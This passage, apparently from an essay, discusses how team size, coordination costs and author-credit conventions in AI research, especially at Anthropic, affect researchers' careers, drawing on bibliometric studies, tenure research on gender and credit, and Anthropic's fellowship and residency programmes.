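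These results are good evidence against working entirely alone, but little evidence on whether 27 people do better than three. The researchers counted any paper with two or more authors as teamwork, and most of the teams were small. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and a larger team has more people to publicise its work.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared team sizes more directly in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and used citations to measure how disruptive each one was. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and low if they cite both. As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers fell by 70 percentiles on this measure, and larger teams tended to develop existing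 ideas.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) have since criticised the measure in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is now more likely to cite both a study and something in that study's own references. This lowers the study's score even if it is just as original as an older one. When they reanalysed the data, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and it became positive for teams of eight or more.

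So Anthropic's large teams may still have original ideas. Even if the 2019 result is right, a safety project may need to develop an existing idea, for example when a promising method works only on toy models. None of these studies can settle the question for AI laboratories, because they compare published work and miss projects that failed or stayed private.

### The cost of coordination

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Five people form 10 pairs, and 50 people form 1,225. If every pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each person spends an hour a week on these conversations in a group of five and more than 12 hours in a group of 50.

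Companies avoid this by dividing people into teams. Ten teams of five have 100 pairs within the teams, and if only the leads talk across teams, that adds 45. The total falls from 1,225 to 145. But information then has to pass through the leads to get from one team to another. If the person who renumbered Ana's test problems were on another team, Ana and Ben might never hear about the renumbering.

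AI agents could reduce the number of people a project needs without reducing its need for chips. An engineer who directs several agents may be able to build what used to take a small team, so Anthropic's projects could stay large with fewer people on each. However, Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. An hour spent coordinating with colleagues can now also delay several agents.

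### One team of 3,500 people?

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees by October 2026. That makes about 6.1 million possible pairs, too many for a single team in which everyone knows what everyone else is doing. The company roughly tripled in size in a year, so about two-thirds of its staff must have been there for less than a year. Its research page lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability, economics, societal impacts, science and testing the limits of its models, and each publishes its own work.

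The best case for "a single cohesive team" is that these groups work on the same models and help each other. The claim is about research, and most of the 3,500 aren't researchers. The circuit-tracing papers depended on several other teams, and the Interpretability team has a joint project with Pretraining. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. These moves spread knowledge, though some happened because AI had taken over people's previous tasks, and a 50% rise could still leave them rare.

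Even some of Anthropic's small projects contribute to the same large one. Its fellowship for outside experts gives each fellow a limited project suited to their background. A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases and an economist might write modelling problems, and both would help test or improve Claude.

Anthropic is now better described as many teams with one main product, which most of them study, build or sell, than as "a single cohesive team". For a researcher choosing a job, the size of the immediate team and its members' freedom to start small projects will probably matter more than whether the whole company counts as one team.

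## Who gets credit, and what a team record tells an employer

Someone who spends two years on a large shared project may finish with one paper and 26 co-authors. Their colleagues know what they did, but an employer elsewhere has to infer their ability from career signals, such as a first-author paper or a reference. An employer learns less from a name on a paper as the team gets larger.

### How academics read an author list

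In machine learning, readers usually assume that the first author did most of the work and that the last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. They can't tell much about the people in between. Authors who shared the lead often mark themselves as equal contributors, though only one of them can come first.

Economists list co-authors alphabetically. *Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons) points out that a joint paper in economics therefore gives no specific information about each author's skills, while a solo paper is a fairly clear signal. Some AI companies also list names alphabetically for their biggest projects. The reference list of *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) includes the full author list for the report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The names run alphabetically from Tongtong Bai and include 24 people named Li, so an employer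 can't tell from the order whether Bai led the project or joined it in the last month.

Universities look for papers that a candidate clearly led, both when hiring and when deciding on tenure (a permanent post). A new professor has to choose questions, raise money and supervise students without their old team. Someone who has only been a middle author may be able to do this, or may have depended on others for ideas.

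Counting papers doesn't settle who deserves credit, because the count depends on how a committee assigns credit to coauthors. A paper with 50 authors counts as 1 for each of them if everyone gets full credit, and as 0.02 if the credit is divided equally. This choice can reverse a comparison between two candidates. Someone with five such papers beats someone with one solo paper by 5 to 1 under full credit, but loses by 0.1 to 1 under equal division.

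Neither figure shows who did what. The first candidate may have designed the main experiment in all five papers, or only fixed a plotting script for each. Both rules also create bad incentives, because full credit lets a team add names without reducing anyone's credit, and equal division rewards a lead author for leaving helpers out.

### Anthropic's author lists

Anthropic tells engineers on its careers page that all its papers have engineers as authors, "often as first author". First authorship is the credit academics value most, so if this is true, it makes the company more attractive to anyone who might want a research career later.

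Outsiders will find the claim hard to check because engineers and researchers at Anthropic share a job title. "Often" could also mean anything from a quarter of the papers to most of them.

The two circuit-tracing papers have 27 authors each, the 2025 workplace survey has seven, and the October 2026 workforce study has four. So even a company that believes in big science publishes some work by small groups. But the workforce study also depended on other people, who had to create and maintain the company-wide records it drew on.

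If a committee divided the credit for a circuit-tracing paper equally among its 27 authors, each of the eight lead or core contributors would get about 0.04 of a paper, the same as each of the other 19. The committee could distinguish the two groups only by reading the contribution statements.

The note at the end of Anthropic's workplace survey is a shorter example. Saffron Huang led the project, designed and ran the surveys, interviews and data analysis, made the figures and wrote the post. Bryan Seethor helped design the surveys and interviews, co-led the data collection, analysed interview themes and managed the timeline. Esin Durmus helped design the experiment and gave detailed direction, Kunal Handa provided infrastructure for the interviews, and Deep Ganguli gave guidance and organisational support.

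The note lists no individual tasks for the other two authors, Miles McCain and Michael Stern. It says only that all the authors gave detailed guidance and feedback. An employer could learn a lot about Huang's contribution from the note, but would have to ask what Stern did.

Even detailed contribution statements have limits. Authors write them about themselves, and colleagues who have to keep working together may prefer a generous description to an accurate one. An employer also can't tell from "designed the surveys" whether the design was good. But the employer can use the statement to decide what to ask the candidate about and which co-author would make a useful reference.

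### Work that stays private

Some of Anthropic's most important work is never published, so it has no author list. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, the company said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined this research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including by making language models more efficient or improving the algorithms that train them. Anthropic has since become a large seller of AI models, so it also has a commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors.

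The company's publications are consistent with that policy. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page counted 50 posts from Alignment, 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of models, and 35 from Interpretability. It listed no Pre-training team. These figures count posts of any length, so they are a better guide to which teams publish than to how much research each team does.

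Suppose two engineers join on the same day. One works on interpretability and publishes four papers in three years. The other finds a way to train the next model with 10% less computing power, which might be worth more to the company than all four papers, but can show outsiders only a job title and the name of the model. This lack of public credit mainly affects people who train models, and the argument for big science is strongest for their work.

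How much the silence hurts the engineer depends on who is evaluating them. The engineer's managers know about the 10%, so the silence needn't affect a promotion. A rival AI company probably employs people who understand what the Pre-training team does and may know someone on it. A university committee has fewer such contacts, and the referees it asks may not be free to describe unpublished methods.

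### How other large projects share credit

Many journals use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles that includes "software", "supervision" and "writing – original draft". Authors say which roles each person filled and can add whether the person led, shared the work equally or supported it. Under CRediT, Huang's work on the survey would cover methodology, investigation, formal analysis, visualisation and the original draft, and Ganguli's would mostly be supervision.

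Standard contribution categories make papers easier to compare, but they are broad for AI research. "Software" covers both a plotting script and the system that trains a model across thousands of chips. An engineer's next employer can learn more from the free-text contribution statements for the circuit-tracing papers than from that one word.

Some AI papers sort contributors into tiers. The contribution statement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of five, seven people who helped analyse the agents' logs, and five other collaborators. It describes the core team's work in detail, for example that Kapoor and Narayanan came up with the project and that Kirgis and Schwartz built the agents. It describes the work of the seven people who helped with the logs in one sentence.

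*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead lists contributors by role, as lead writers, chapter leads, core writers or members of a larger writing group. An outsider can see that a chapter lead had more responsibility than a member of the writing group, but not what either of them wrote.

AI agents make contribution statements harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that they used AI as a coding assistant, for copyediting and to help analyse the logs, and the core team takes full responsibility for the result, including any mistakes. But an employer can no longer assume that someone who "implemented the agents" could write the code themselves. The person may instead have been good at deciding what to build and noticing when the AI got it wrong, which could be more valuable but is harder to see from outside.

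Particle physicists have dealt with very long author lists for decades. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, normally list all qualifying authors alphabetically, including people who built or ran the detector but had no part in the analysis. New members qualify by doing technical work for the collaboration for an agreed period. The experiments' joint 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson has more than 5,000 authors, so dividing the credit equally would give each author less than 0.0002 of a paper.

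This rule is fair to the people who build the equipment, but it makes the author list almost useless for hiring. Physicists rely instead on letters from senior members who saw the candidate's work, internal notes with shorter author lists, conference talks, working groups the candidate has led, and other signals. This system depends on trusted insiders, so young physicists can lose out if few people know them or their supervisors write weak letters.

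AI companies could copy parts of this. A company that can't publish a training method could still confirm who led the data work for a named model. The confirmation would give away little to competitors, and a departing engineer could show it to anyone.

### What happens when employers have to guess

Unclear credit affects some people more than others. For *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (2020), Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues collected the CVs of 613 economists who came up for tenure at a top-35 US economics department between 1985 and 2014. Of the 476 men, 73% received tenure, compared with 52% of the 137 women, though the men and women had published about the same number of papers.

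The researchers then estimated how much each extra paper raised a person's chance of tenure, after allowing for citations, journal quality, field and institution:

| One additional paper | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written alone | 9.5 points | 15.5 points |
| Written with others | 7.4 points | 4.7 points |

For men, a joint paper was therefore worth almost four-fifths as much as a solo one, which is closer to full credit than to an equal split. For women, it was worth less than a third as much. The penalty came almost entirely from papers that women wrote with men, which each added only 1.8 points. A paper written only with other women added 10.4 points, though that estimate is imprecise. Sarsons and colleagues calculated that treating women's papers like men's would close 8.5 points of the 22-point gap in tenure rates.

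The researchers couldn't rule out from CVs alone that the women had contributed less to their joint papers, so they ran two experiments. In the first, people took short quizzes alone, and 506 other participants predicted how those people would do on a second quiz. When the participants saw each person's own score on a maths quiz, they predicted no significant difference between men and women. When they saw only the combined score of a man and a woman, they predicted that the woman would score about a quarter of a point lower out of five.

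That guess was close to the real average gap of 0.21 points on the first maths quiz. So the participants may have been roughly right about the average, but they still gave too little credit to any woman who had outscored her partner. On grammar, where women did better on average, participants favoured women only after seeing the averages, and then predicted a much larger gap than the real one.

In the second experiment, 479 recruiters chose candidates from short résumés and earned more if the candidates they chose had scored well. Gender made no difference when recruiters saw individual scores. When they saw only a pair's combined score, male recruiters tended to favour the man and female recruiters the woman, although the male recruiters' preference was statistically significant in only one of the two tasks. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, so there was no significant bias overall.

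The tenure results may not carry over to machine learning, where author order gives committees more information. In an appendix, Sarsons and colleagues studied sociologists, taking into account how many papers each person was first author on. They found no evidence that women in sociology were penalized for writing with others. They suggest this is because sociology has more women, but it may also help if committees can see who led the work.

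In both experiments the bias disappeared when people could see what each individual had done. This is a good reason for large AI teams to write detailed contribution statements, particularly for authors in the middle of the list. The economists didn't seem to know about the bias. In a survey, men and women expected almost the same benefit from a joint paper in a top journal.

### Mentored projects as a signal

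The Anthropic Fellows Program gives people without a research record a way to get one. According to Anthropic's latest announcement, fellows don't need a doctorate, previous machine-learning experience or published papers. Anthropic started the program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and it now runs for four months. Mentors from the company pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Fellows receive a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the US and about $15,000 a month for computing.

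The programme avoids two of the problems with large private projects. Fellows mostly use open models and other tools from outside the company, and they aim to produce something public, such as a paper. Credit is also fairly clear. In an April advertisement, Anthropic (2026) named fellows first and mentors separately, for example crediting the project that released the circuit-tracing software to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, "with mentorship from" Ameisen and Lindsey.

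Many fellows go on to work for Anthropic, though the published figures have changed. In an advertisement for applications due by January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. By April, it applied the 80% figure to only "one of our earlier cohorts" and gave the share with offers as 25–50%. In the autumn, it reported that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025, that over 65% had published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company.

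These figures don't necessarily show a decline. Someone can turn down an offer, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. The programme has also grown a lot, and the early cohorts may have been unusually strong.

The figures also don't show how much the fellowship itself helps. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, so many fellows could probably have found a good job anyway. The fellowship still gives the company a four-month trial of each fellow.

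At least one person, Judy Shen, seems to have moved quickly from a mentored project to mentoring. The April advertisement lists her as both the first-named author of a past project on how AI affects people's skills and a potential mentor for new fellows.

The 2026 Residency is for people who already have a strong record in another field. Anthropic gives each resident a mentor and pays a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of six weeks, three months or six months. Applications closed only in November, so there are no results yet. Anthropic's *Resident*, a listing from 2024 or earlier, described residencies of 6 to 12 months for people moving into machine learning from other fields.

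A residency lets a physics professor find out whether they are good at AI research and like it, and show an employer the same. They don't need it to prove that they can lead research. A six-week residency fits into a summer break, so they can try the work without giving up their post. But six weeks is very little time to finish a project in a new field, and six months would produce better evidence.

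### A student, an engineer and a departing researcher

A doctoral student who wants to work at Anthropic should still try to lead at least one paper. Leading one counts as the independent research that the company wants at the top of a résumé, and it keeps a university career possible. According to Anthropic, about half its technical staff have PhDs, so a doctorate is common there but not essential. It matters more for some jobs, such as Anthropic's fellowship for philosophers, economists and other outside experts, which requires a PhD, completed or in progress, or equivalent research experience.

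If the student's best work is a small part of a 50-author paper, they should say on their résumé exactly what they built or discovered, and choose a reference who watched them do it. A famous last author who barely knows them would be less useful.

An engineer without published papers has better prospects at Anthropic than at a university. About half the company's technical staff had no machine-learning experience when they joined. That figure covers only people who were hired, so it doesn't show an applicant's chances. Many of them may have had outstanding records in other fields, and the company now hires a smaller share of junior people than it used to.

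The engineer can point to evidence that doesn't depend on authorship. An Anthropic advertisement for security fellows lists open-source contributions, reported software vulnerabilities and bug bounties (payments for finding security flaws), each of which can be credited to one person. The company also wants a history of doing the "dirty work" behind good results. That work rarely shows up in public, so the engineer needs a former colleague who will vouch for it. Since an AI agent may have written much of the code, the engineer should also be ready to explain why they built it that way.

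When a researcher leaves Anthropic for a university, the team they worked on matters most. An Interpretability researcher may have several public papers with clear contribution statements, while someone from Pre-training may have done equally good work but have only references to show a hiring committee. The Pre-training researcher would probably need to publish for a year or two first, perhaps in a more junior post or at another company.

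Returning to a university is easier for researchers who never gave up their job there. Sam Bowman, who leads a research group at Anthropic, is on leave from his post as an associate professor at New York University, according to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He therefore doesn't depend on a hiring committee to go back. Few people early in their careers have that option. Before accepting an offer, they should ask whether the team publishes, who decides the author order, and whether the company would let them lead and publish a small project of their own.
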